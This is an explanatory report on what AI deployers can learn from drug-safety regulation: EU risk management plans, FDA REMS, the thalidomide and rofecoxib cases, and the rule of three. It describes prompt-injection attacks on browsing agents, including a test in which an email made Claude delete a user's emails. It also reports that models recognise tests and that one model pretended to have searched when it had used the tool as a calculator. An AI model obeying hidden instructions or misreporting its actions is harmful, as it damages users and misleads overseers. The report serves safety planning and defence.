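# Risk Plans Before Launch and Safety Monitoring After It: What AI Deployers Can Learn from Drug Regulation

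## Why can testing before launch not settle whether a product is safe?

Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing and preventing harm from medicines, especially after they go on sale. Regulators require it because clinical trials before approval miss some harms. To sell a new medicine in the European Union, a company must file a risk management plan that lists the harms it fears and explains how it will study and reduce them. The company must also keep watching for harm while the medicine is on sale.

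AI companies face a similar problem when they add a tool capability to an existing product. A tool capability lets an AI model do more than write text, such as search the web, operate a browser or control a computer. In October 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released an updated Claude that could move a cursor, click and type on a computer. Anthropic explained in *Developing a computer use model* that it had trained this skill on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and had kept the model off the internet during training for safety reasons. After the release, developers could connect it to almost any software.

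In this report, a deployer is the company that offers an AI product or feature to users, whether or not it trained the model. Before launch, a deployer is in roughly the same position as a drug maker at approval. It has results from a limited number of uses and has to decide whether to expose far more people to the product.

### Three kinds of web access

An AI that answers from memory draws on its training and what the user gives it. Its answer may be wrong or out of date, but a stranger cannot insert text into the conversation by editing a web page, and nothing else happens until a person acts on the answer.

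An AI that searches the web reads text written by strangers. This makes prompt injection possible, in which someone hides instructions in content the AI reads, such as a web page or email, in an attempt to make it act against its user. If the AI can only read and reply, the most likely damage is a distorted answer.

An AI that acts in a browser with the user's logins can carry out the hidden instructions. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* described a test in which a malicious email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons. While working through the inbox, Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Newer defences stopped that particular attack. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas is a browser with an agent that clicks and types for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarded private emails,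 money sent to strangers and deleted files among the possible results of a successful attack.

OpenAI also offers intermediate options. Atlas has a logged-out mode, in which the agent can browse without access to the user's accounts, and "Watch Mode" pauses the agent on sensitive sites if the user looks away from the tab.

### Harms, suspicions and denominators

Suppose a man starts a new sleeping tablet and breaks his wrist in a fall three days later. This is an adverse event, meaning any harm that follows use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. He may have tripped. If a regulator receives a dozen similar reports, most of them from the first week of treatment, it has a signal, which is information suggesting a new or changed link between a product and a harm, strong enough to justify investigation but not proof of cause. To judge how large the problem is, the regulator also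 needs the exposure, the number of people, sessions or actions in which the harm could have occurred. Twelve falls among 2,000 users would be alarming, but twelve among two million might be fewer than expected by chance.

The same terms apply to software. If a user finds a folder empty after an agent has tidied it, that is an adverse event, even if it later turns out that a colleague emptied the folder.

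### What clinical trials miss

Much of today's drug safety system exists because of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. It went on sale in Germany in the late 1950s and spread to more than 50 countries. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* (Alvaro, Müller and colleagues, 2025) recounts how cases of a rare limb malformation appeared in newborns, and how the Australian obstetrician William McBride linked them to the drug in a 1961 letter to *The Lancet*. Thalidomide harmed an estimated 12,000 infants, about 40% of whom died, and governments responded with the first comprehensive drug safety rules. Trials still often leave out pregnant women, as *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* notes, so trials alone would be a poor defence against a similar disaster.

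Trials are also small. European, US and Japanese regulators share a standard for long-term treatments of non-life-threatening conditions, published as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). It sets an expected total of about 1,500 people, of whom 300 to 600 should take the drug for six months and 100 for a year. Under this standard, trials are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

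Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023. About half had been studied in fewer than 1,000 people before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. The overall median fell from roughly 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onward.

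Trials before launch are also short. Among 154 ordinary medicines for chronic use, Bouwman and colleagues could confirm that 54% met the guideline's six-month criterion and 73% the twelve-month one. The true shares may be higher, since the public assessment reports often omitted the figure. But even a year is short for a drug that someone may take for decades. Alvaro and colleagues note that aspirin was first synthesised in 1897, but nobody recognised that it could cause gastric bleeding until 39 years later.

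Patients in drug trials differ from those who will later take the drug. Serra‐Burriel, Schlossmacher and Vokinger (2026), in *Quantification of Age and Sex Ratio Differences between Trial and Target Population*, compared participants in the trials behind 458 US drugs with the people who have the diseases. Trial participants were on average 4.8 years younger, and 9.9 years younger for diseases whose average patient is over 70. The share of women was 4.3 percentage points lower in the trials. Such gaps can matter because drugs can affect men and women differently. For example, women clear the sleeping drug zolpidem more slowly than men and are more impaired the next day.

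Finally, trial participants take the drug under supervision, while people at home skip doses and combine medicines. *Assessing short-term risk of ischemic stroke in relation to all prescribed medications* lists fixed treatment regimens among the reasons trials miss side effects. Its example is rofecoxib, a painkiller that left the market after larger trials showed a cardiovascular risk. Companies also design trials mainly to show that a drug works, as Lexchin (2015) observed in *Why are there deadly drugs?*, so the trials detect only fairly common safety problems.

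### What AI tests miss

Testing a browser agent on live websites can itself cause harm. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) points out that any unreleased model with access to live systems could leak data or make damaging changes during the evaluation. Testers therefore build imitations of those systems.

Simulated tool responses can be hard to tell from real ones. The OpenAI team had a second AI model simulate the responses, and asked a third to pick the real run out of a pair. When the simulator had little information, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original run, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only network access, that rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. But these were coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees,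 for which the team had detailed records, and testers can't have such records for a website that an attacker will put up next month.

Attack tests depend on what testers already know. Before its 2025 browser pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for the later product, reports a success rate below 0.08%. That is a large improvement, even allowing for the different tests. But the newer test combines techniques "known" to be effective, and the page warns that the test may not cover novel attacks.

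Anthropic reports that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, while OpenAI trained an automated attacker that found strategies its human testers and outside reports had missed. These findings can both be true. If they are, each method catches some attacks that the other misses, and the two together may still miss others. The human testers are also mostly specialists, who use the product differently from everyone else. OpenAI advises users against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", presumably because ordinary people make them.

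Long agent runs are also harder to test, because they are expensive to stage and slow to check, so a test budget covers fewer of them. A run can involve hundreds of tool calls, and OpenAI's automated attacker led the agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps. Williams and colleagues based their main forecasts on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, regenerating only the next response in each. Most of these forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the team badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

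Testing an AI model before launch has a weakness that drug trials do not, because the model may be able to tell that it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. This does not show that models behave better when they recognise a test, but it does make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons, finding that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a system behaves in the real world.

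### The rule of three

Even a perfectly realistic test runs into arithmetic. Suppose a product causes a particular harm with probability *p* at each use, and that the uses are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in *n* uses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

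*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, if no harm appears in *n* independent uses, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. The regulators' guideline uses the same calculation to conclude that 100 patients treated for a year without a serious event give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no higher than 3%.

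If nobody in a trial of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could therefore still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 cases if a million people then took the drug. Lexchin's estimate that trials of at most about 5,000 patients can miss harms rarer than about 1 in 1,700 fits the same formula.

Now take an AI agent that does some specific damage once in 100,000 sessions. The chance that testers see it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ:

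| Test sessions | Chance of seeing the harm at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 1% |
| 10,000 | about 10% |
| 100,000 | about 63% |
| 300,000 | about 95% |

A problem that occurs in one of every 100,000 sessions would occur about ten times a day in a product with a million daily sessions. Test sets are much smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put their size at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day.

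Even 300,000 sessions give only a good chance of seeing the failure once, and somebody still has to recognise it. A single heart attack in a trial of older patients is almost no evidence about the drug without a comparison group. Assuming that runs are independent also makes AI testing look more informative than it is. A tester learns much less from a thousand runs against the same ten imitation websites than from a thousand runs on different ones. An attacker who finds a working injection can also place it in front of many users at once, so a past failure rate may not hold.

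Testers can sometimes do better than the rule allows by recording more than whether each test passed or failed. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to draw out a bad response, even when it had not yet done so, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries resemble real ones and that someone has already named the behaviour to look for. Both assumptions are harder to meet with a new tool. Williams and colleagues concede that old conversations may not bring out risks that a new capability introduces.

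Testing for harms that nobody has named takes far more sessions than testing for one named in advance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, worked out when a tester can stop and be 95% confident that the next session is unlikely to reveal a new kind of failure. On a dataset of real coding sessions, getting that likelihood below 10% took about 3,000 sessions on average. For a single named harm, 30 sessions in which it never occurred would give the same bound. Their method also counts every new failure equally, whether it is a clumsy edit or a deleted database. They write that no amount of sampling can bound the expected damage if an event too rare to show up in any feasible sample can do unlimited damage.

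## What must be planned before a medicine goes on sale?

European regulators approve medicines knowing that the trials have missed some harms, so they require the company to set out what is still uncertain about the medicine's safety in a risk management plan (RMP). The company submits the plan with its application to sell the medicine, and the regulators assess the two together. For EU-wide approvals, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) does this with the help of a committee that specialises in safety. The committee's work in August 2023 included the plan for arpraziquantel, a then-unapproved treatment for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis in young children, according to its minutes (EMA, 2023).

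A plan often changes during the assessment. Under EMA's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)*, the company numbers its first versions 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and numbers updates after approval from 1.1 upwards. The template also lists the questions that assessors will consider, so the company knows them in advance. Two of these are whether the company has described suitable methods for checking that its safety measures work, and whether the public summary is free of promotion.

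### The international guideline

The core of the plan comes from the November 2004 guideline ICH E2E, *Pharmacovigilance Planning*. ICH, now the International Council for Harmonisation, is a body in which regulators and drug companies write shared technical standards. It also produced the 1995 guideline on how many people should take a drug before approval.

E2E has two main components. The company summarises the medicine's known risks, suspected risks and gaps in the evidence in a safety specification, then explains how it will investigate them in a pharmacovigilance plan. For each concern, the company states what it wants to find out, what it will do, why it chose that method, how it will follow progress and when it will report. If a medicine raises no special concerns, routine monitoring is enough.

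E2E advises companies setting those deadlines to consider when enough people will have taken the medicine for the harm in question to show up, and when study results are due. A review after one year is of little use if hardly anyone has taken the medicine by then.

Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, records in *ICH topic E 2 E* that the country has adopted the guideline. The US published it as non-binding guidance in 2005. ICH's 2025 changes to its safety standards were to related guidelines. It adopted a revised guideline on handling individual safety reports and a new one on safety studies that use real-world data, such as health records (Eglovitch, 2025, *ICH announces new topics, adopts harmonized template for clinical trial protocols*).

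E2E does not cover ways of reducing risk, such as warnings to doctors. The EU added these, so its plan has three main parts: what the company knows and doesn't know, how it will learn more, and how it will limit harm in the meantime.

### Three kinds of safety concern

Module V of EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) sets out the detailed EU rules and divides safety concerns into important identified risks, important potential risks and missing information. The first plan for Comirnaty, BioNTech and Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, contained all three. EMA published it when the EU approved the vaccine in December 2020.

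An important identified risk is a harm that sufficient scientific evidence shows the medicine causes, and that is likely to affect the balance of benefits and risks. Comirnaty's plan listed anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, as one. Cases had already appeared in countries that started vaccinating earlier that month. Sore arms were far more common, but the plan did not treat them as a safety concern because they did not threaten the vaccine's overall value or require special precautions.

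An important potential risk is a harm that the company has scientific grounds to suspect but cannot yet attribute to the medicine. The grounds may come from animal studies or similar products. The harm belongs in the plan if confirming it would change the balance of benefits and risks. Comirnaty's plan listed vaccine-associated enhanced disease, in which a vaccinated person who later catches the infection becomes sicker than an unvaccinated person would. The Comirnaty trial had shown no sign of it, but researchers had seen it in the 1960s with an experimental vaccine against another respiratory virus, and in some animal studies of coronavirus vaccines.

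Missing information is a gap in knowledge about a group of patients or a kind of use that the company expects after launch. The Comirnaty plan had six such entries:

- pregnancy and breastfeeding
- people with weakened immune systems
- frail people with other illnesses
- people with autoimmune or inflammatory disorders
- use alongside other vaccines
- long-term safety

A gap in the trial data belongs on the plan's list only if the company has a scientific reason to think that the medicine might be less safe in that group or use than in the people already studied. Without this requirement, the list would include every combination of age, illness and medication that the trials missed, and the serious gaps would be hard to find. EMA's 2017 revision of Module V focused plans on concerns that call for further study or specific action, partly to keep the plans in proportion to the risk.

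The safety specification also contains the evidence behind the list. The company describes the patients it expects to treat, the results of animal studies, how many people took the medicine in trials and which groups the trials left out. Under Module V, identified risks can include harms from medication errors, interactions with other drugs and use outside the approved purpose, so a company can't leave a foreseeable harm out of the plan just because it would come from someone using the product wrongly.

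### Studies with deadlines

Every medicine needs routine pharmacovigilance, in which the company collects reports of suspected harm, searches them for signals and sends regular safety reviews to the authorities. The company may also prepare a standard set of follow-up questions for a particular concern. BioNTech and Pfizer had one for people who caught COVID-19 after vaccination. The questions covered how severe the illness was, because a report listing only "COVID-19" could not have shown whether the vaccine had made the disease worse.

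When routine monitoring can't answer a safety question, the company adds studies, which may be laboratory experiments, clinical trials or analyses of health records. For each study, the plan gives the objective, the safety concerns it addresses, its status and the deadlines for its protocols and reports. The Comirnaty plan included a trial in pregnant women and several studies of vaccinated people in ordinary care. The companies also had to follow participants in the main trial for up to two years and submit the final report by December 2023. EU regulators made that report a condition of the vaccine's approval.

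Some planned studies are therefore legally binding conditions. For medicines with EU-wide approval, the European Commission can fine a company up to 5% of its EU turnover for breaching certain obligations, including some safety duties.

### Reducing the harm, and checking that it worked

Companies try to limit known risks while they study the uncertain ones. Routine measures include warnings in the product information, limits on pack size and prescription requirements. The product information for Comirnaty, for example, advised staff to have treatment for anaphylaxis ready and to observe people for at least 15 minutes after vaccination.

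Some risks need stronger measures. Thalidomide returned to the EU market in 2008 as a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Its plan includes a pregnancy prevention programme. Bahri (2025), in *Update on the EU-Good Pharmacovigilance Practices (EU-GVP)*, sets out the minimum contents of such a programme:

- a rule against using the medicine in pregnancy, sometimes with an exception for patients who have no suitable alternative
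- counselling about the risk
- steps to avoid pregnancy
- pregnancy tests
- supervision by a specialist or experienced doctor, with regular reviews
- a reminder on the outer packaging
- safety material for patients and for health professionals

These measures can also keep patients from getting treatment. Bahri, who works at EMA but was giving personal views, cites the principle that they should not do so when no suitable alternative exists.

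The company must also plan how to check whether its extra measures work. For a pregnancy prevention programme, process indicators could include whether doctors received the safety material, understood it and ordered pregnancy tests before prescribing. The outcome indicator is how many pregnancies are still exposed to the medicine. The company needs both kinds, because doctors might read the material without changing what they do, and exposed pregnancies might fall only because fewer women are taking the medicine.

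EMA updated its guidance on these measures in August 2024. According to RAPS (2024), a regulatory society's news service, the changes drew partly on implementation science, the study of how to get measures adopted in practice. *GVP Updates* explains that the new guidance applies to new applications and new measures, but not immediately to existing ones. When a company revises an existing measure, it should apply the guidance only if this would make the measure more effective without making it less familiar to patients and professionals. Software companies can redesign a warning very quickly, so the same caution seems sensible for them.

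### When the plan must change

Under Module V, a company must submit a new version of the plan when its list of safety concerns changes, or when it adds or substantially alters a special study or safety measure. The authorities can also request one. A significant change to the authorisation can require one too, for example if the company wants approval to use the medicine for a new disease, in children or by a different route.

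BioNTech and Pfizer soon had to add two important identified risks to Comirnaty's plan: inflammation of the heart muscle (myocarditis) and of the sac around the heart (pericarditis). They did so after EMA's safety committee concluded in July 2021 that the vaccine could, very rarely, cause either condition. The first plan had listed neither, and the trial was too small to settle the matter. About 22,000 participants had received the vaccine. By the rule of three, even zero cases among them would have left a rate of about 1 in 7,000 plausible. The number of young men, the group at greatest risk, was far smaller.

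The revision of Module V is overdue. Bahri (2024) expected a public consultation on the third revision in 2025, but a year later Bahri expected it in the second quarter of 2026. EMA's *PRAC workplan 2026*, the programme of the safety committee, also includes the revision. But EMA's page on the guidelines, *Good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, lists no document under consultation, so the 2017 version remains the basis for new plans.

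New EU law will bring a larger change. The new regulation and directive enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. Under a February 2026 compromise text of the directive, published by the Council of the EU (2026), the maker of a generic or a biosimilar (a close copy of a biological medicine) would not have to file a plan if the original medicine needs no additional safety measures and still had its authorisation when the maker applied. For some modified versions of existing medicines, the plan would cover only the differences from the original, under the same conditions.

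### The American system

The US has no single equivalent of the EU plan. Before 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually had to rely on companies' promises to carry out safety studies after approval. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 allowed the agency to require such studies and, separately, a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS).

The FDA requires a REMS when it decides that ordinary labelling is not enough to ensure that a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. It can do so before approval, or later if new safety information emerges. A REMS may consist of a leaflet for patients or a programme of communication with doctors, but the strictest control who can get the drug. Only certified doctors may prescribe thalidomide, and only certified pharmacies may dispense it. Patients must enrol in the drug's REMS, and women who could become pregnant need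 regular pregnancy tests. The law generally requires the company to assess how well a new REMS is working by 18 months, three years and seven years after approval.

The FDA can also end a strategy. Clozapine, a drug for schizophrenia, can cause a dangerous fall in white blood cells, and its REMS tied dispensing to reported blood tests. In June 2025 the FDA ended the programme but left the warnings on the label. It had concluded that the programme was no longer necessary and made the drug harder to get.

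The FDA can require a study after approval only to assess a known serious risk, investigate a signal of one, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest is possible. The agency must also find that adverse event reports and its own active surveillance, which means systematically searching records for harm, would not be enough. Before requiring a full clinical trial, it must find that a less demanding study would not be enough.

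The FDA used this power when it gave Comirnaty full approval in August 2021. By then it knew of the risk of myocarditis and pericarditis, and it decided that it could not measure that risk well enough from reports and its own surveillance. It ordered several studies, each with a timetable. For one US study, the companies had to submit the final protocol by the end of August 2021, complete the study by June 2025 and deliver the final report by October 2025. The FDA can fine companies that miss such deadlines without good cause.

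The EU plan is the more useful model for a company launching a product whose main dangers may still be unclear, because an EU applicant must list what it does not know even if no regulator has raised a concern. The US system adds less paperwork for drugs that seem safe, but the FDA's strategies and required studies begin with a risk that the agency has already identified.

### What a plan for a browsing agent could look like

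Adding browser control to an AI assistant resembles giving an existing medicine by a new route. Most of the product stays the same, but it can now cause harm in new ways. The company could follow the EU's approach to modified medicines and write a plan that covers only the differences, if it has already written one for the original assistant.

The table compares Comirnaty's first plan with a possible counterpart for an AI agent that browses the web and acts in the user's accounts. The AI column is an illustration with invented numbers and does not describe any company's plan.

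| Part of the plan | Comirnaty, December 2020 | AI browsing agent (illustration only) |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure before launch | About 22,000 people vaccinated in the main trial, with a median follow-up of two months | 20,000 test sessions, mostly short, in English and on imitation websites |
| Important identified risk | Anaphylaxis | The agent follows instructions hidden in a web page or email |
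| Important potential risk | Vaccine-associated enhanced disease | Users grow tired of approval requests and confirm a harmful payment or deletion without reading it |
| Missing information | Six entries, including pregnancy and long-term safety | Users with accessibility needs, non-English pages, very long sessions |
| Routine monitoring | Collection and analysis of reports, with monthly safety summaries | A report button, standard follow-up questions and a weekly review by named staff |
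| Additional studies and milestones | A trial in pregnant women; final report on the main trial due December 2023 | A comparison of unwanted actions on English and non-English pages, due after 300,000 non-English sessions |
| Risk minimisation | Treatment at hand and at least 15 minutes' observation | Logged-out browsing by default; the user's approval before the agent pays, sends or deletes |
| Measuring the effect | No separate study, because the plan had only routine measures | Share of harmful requests that volunteers refuse in a test; unwanted actions per 100,000 live sessions |
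| Update | Myocarditis and pericarditis added in 2021 | A new version before the agent can use saved passwords or the company admits users under 18 |

Each of the three gaps in the AI column meets EMA's requirement for a reason to suspect a difference. A person who uses a screen reader may miss a warning that appears only as a coloured banner. A filter trained mostly on English attacks may fail to catch the same attacks in Turkish. In a long session, the agent reads more text from strangers and has more chances to lose track of the user's original request. "Users in Portugal" would not qualify on its own, because once the plan covers language, a user's country gives no reason to expect a different result.

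The deadline in the table depends on the number of sessions because AI products can spread much faster than medicines. If the agent completed 300,000 independent sessions without a particular harm, the upper bound on that harm's rate would be about 1 in 100,000 by the rule of three. A pilot with 10,000 sessions a day would take a month to reach 300,000, but a product with a million sessions a day would take about seven hours. A first safety review three months after launch would suit the pilot but be far too late for the larger product.

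One part of the medical plan is hard to copy. EU regulators approve a medicine for a stated disease and group of patients, so they can weigh its benefits and risks for those people. A browsing agent has no approved purpose, and the same user may ask it to compare train times and then to cancel an insurance policy. A mistake hardly matters in the first task but could leave the user uninsured in the second. The deployer would therefore have to choose which uses to support, or assess a few broad types of task separately.

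### What changes when the plan comes first

A company that plans early can collect information that would be hard or impossible to get later. After Comirnaty's approval, its makers offered the vaccine to trial participants who had received a placebo, and the trial gradually lost its comparison group. A separate trial in pregnant women was meant to enrol about 4,000 but recruited only about 350, as health authorities began to recommend the vaccine in pregnancy. The wider plan also included studies in ordinary care, which could still provide evidence. An AI company may lose its comparison group too if it gives everyone a new feature on the same day. It could first measure how often people delete the wrong file or pay the wrong person without the agent, and leave the feature off for a randomly chosen group. It would also need to decide before launch what each session record contains, because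 investigators can't examine actions that weren't recorded.

Writing the plan before launch also makes it easier for employees to get a concern investigated. After launch, customers depend on the product and managers have sales to protect, so an employee who raises a new concern has to persuade managers that a few odd incidents justify an investigation. If the concern is in the plan, the company has already agreed to investigate it, and the employee only has to ask whether the work is on schedule.

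Commercial pressure also exists before launch, because a company that wants quick approval has a reason to keep its list of concerns short. In the EU, the regulator can send that list back. An AI deployer that writes a plan only for itself has no such check unless it gives an independent reviewer the power to delay the launch. A later section covers what the law requires of AI companies.

The UK asks for a plan even before a medicine has a licence. Its Early Access to Medicines Scheme lets some seriously ill patients receive promising unlicensed medicines. The template in *Guidance on the Early Access to Medicines Scheme (EAMS)* covers safety concerns, monitoring and risk minimisation. The closest equivalent in AI is a limited preview, which exposes real users to a product that the company considers unfinished. By the UK's reasoning, a preview needs a risk plan even if it has few users.

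A dated plan also lets people outside the company check whether it followed through. Anyone can read Comirnaty's first plan and see whether the promised studies appeared. Without a plan, an outsider who sees no evidence of harm can't tell whether the company looked carefully or not at all. EMA used to publish only a summary of the plan for most medicines. According to its *Risk management plans* (2023), since 20 October 2023 it has published the main body of the plan for every medicine with EU-wide approval, along with the annexes containing the special follow-up forms and details of additional safety measures.

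An AI company would have reason to withhold some details, since a full account of an agent's weaknesses could help attackers. It could still publish its list of concerns, its study deadlines and each dated revision, and show the details of unfixed attacks only to an outside reviewer. Readers could then see whether the company had quietly moved a missed deadline or dropped a safety concern from the list. Medicine has two decades of experience that bear on whether such plans reduce harm in practice.

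## Do safety plans made before launch work for medicines?

Regulators often discover serious harms after approval, and companies finish many of the studies they owe, though often late. It is much less clear whether the warnings and restrictions in safety plans reduce harm, because hardly anyone has compared medicines with a plan to similar medicines without one.

### Harms found after approval

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label) and FDA safety communications. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the 222 medicines (32%) had at least one such event. There were 123 events in total, of which only 3 were withdrawals. Among the 71 affected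 medicines, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and for three-quarters of them it was at least two and a half years.

Medicines with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit, had about twice the rate of later safety events than other medicines did. So did medicines approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision. This fits the idea that medicines approved with less certainty have more unexpected safety problems later, although the FDA may also watch them more closely.

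These figures count the harms that the FDA found and acted on. A country that never looked for harms would record no safety events, so a high count may partly reflect good monitoring.

The share of drugs with a later safety event also depends on how a study defines an event. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 36 (69%) had a later safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. But most of the actions were new entries under "warnings and precautions" on the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count. Six drugs received boxed warnings, four had safety communications and two left the market for safety reasons. By Downing and colleagues' definition, at most 12 of the 52 (23%) had an event.

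Finding a harm does not guarantee quick action. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013. The median time from the first report of harm to the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for medicines launched after 1960. Only 43 of the 462 were withdrawn worldwide. For newer medicines, the first report tended to come sooner after launch, but earlier reports did not lead to correspondingly faster withdrawals.

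Some of the apparent improvement may also be an artefact, because newer medicines have had less time to be withdrawn. A medicine launched in 2000 could enter the data only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years, while one launched in 1960 had half a century. The data therefore miss recent medicines whose harms take decades to emerge.

For 71% of the withdrawn medicines, the best available evidence was case reports. These can be persuasive when the harm is unusual, as with thalidomide, but they are much less useful for a harm as common as a heart attack.

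### Rofecoxib

The FDA approved the painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Merck had developed it to cause less stomach damage than older anti-inflammatory drugs. Bombardier and colleagues tested this in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis and published the results in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000. Rofecoxib caused fewer serious stomach and gut problems than the older drug naproxen, but 0.4% of the people taking it had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen.

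The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. Information about the heart findings was added to the label in April 2002, and Merck kept selling the drug until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew rofecoxib because of a different trial, which was testing whether the drug prevented bowel polyps. In that trial, 46 of 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or related event, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo (Bresalier and colleagues, 2005).

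Nobody knows how many people the drug harmed. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, first estimated that it caused about 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the US up to 2003. In 2005, Graham and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that there were 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease over the drug's time on the market. Merck disputed Graham's conclusions. Researchers make such estimates by multiplying the number of users by their normal risk of heart disease and by the drug's effect on that risk, so modest changes in the assumptions can change the total by tens of thousands.

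Gaffney (2013), in *Government Report Shows Endemic Deficiencies in REMS Assessments*, names rofecoxib as the most notable of the scandals that people saw as the reason for the US risk strategies created in 2007. Before then, according to the FDA's *Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, the agency could require studies after approval in only three situations: accelerated approvals, postponed studies in children, and drugs approved on animal evidence because human trials would be unethical or impractical. None of these covered heart risks in adults taking an ordinary painkiller.

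Merck might have had to list heart attacks as a potential risk when it launched rofecoxib if it had needed a plan like those the EU now requires. Researchers had already found that the drug reduced the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and discourages clots. If the FDA had had its current powers, it could also have ordered a safety trial with a deadline after seeing the naproxen comparison.

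A rough calculation suggests how long such a trial might have taken. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of risk at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65 events

In the polyp trial, the placebo group had 0.78 events per 100 patient-years. If rofecoxib doubled that rate, the average across both groups would be 1.17, and a trial would need about 5,600 patient-years to record 65 events. A trial of 10,000 people could reach that many patient-years in about seven months of follow-up. Even with a year for recruitment, a trial that began in early 2001 could have reported in 2002.

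The weak point is the assumption that the risk doubles from the start. Merck said the difference in the polyp trial appeared only after 18 months of treatment, but other researchers disputed this. If Merck was right, a seven-month trial would have missed the increased risk. A plan also would not have helped anyone interpret the first trial, since Merck and the FDA had both seen those results in 2000. Its main benefit would have been a deadline for Merck to produce better evidence, provided Merck met it.

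### Unfinished studies

Companies often miss such dates. Woloshin and colleagues examined 614 studies (the total given by The Rheumatologist) that companies had to carry out under requirements or agreements from 2009 and 2010. *FDA Disputes Article Highlighting Lackluster Oversight of Postmarketing Studies* (Mezher, 2017) reports that after five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or still under way, and 20% had not started.

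FDA officials replied that 88% of required studies were progressing on schedule. They objected that Woloshin and colleagues had mixed required studies with voluntary commitments, and that companies might have started and later ended some of the studies counted as never started. They also said some delays were justified, for example when a change in standard treatment made the original study design unsuitable.

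The two sides also measured different things. Woloshin and colleagues followed a fixed group of studies and counted how many were finished, while the FDA tracked whether studies were on schedule. Under the definitions in the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* for fiscal 2024, a study that has not begun counts as on schedule until its planned start date passes. New studies therefore improve the FDA's overall figure before anyone has started work on them.

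New requirements raised the share of studies that were on schedule in 2024. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 1,147 of 1,636 open required studies (70%) were on schedule. That includes most of the 252 requirements the FDA had set that year, 220 of which were still waiting to start. Without that year's requirements, the share falls to about 66%. Among the 316 requirements from fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% after at least six years, and another 24% were delayed. The drop from 88% to 70% does not show that companies have become slower, because the mix of open studies changes every year. The FDA warns against such comparisons.

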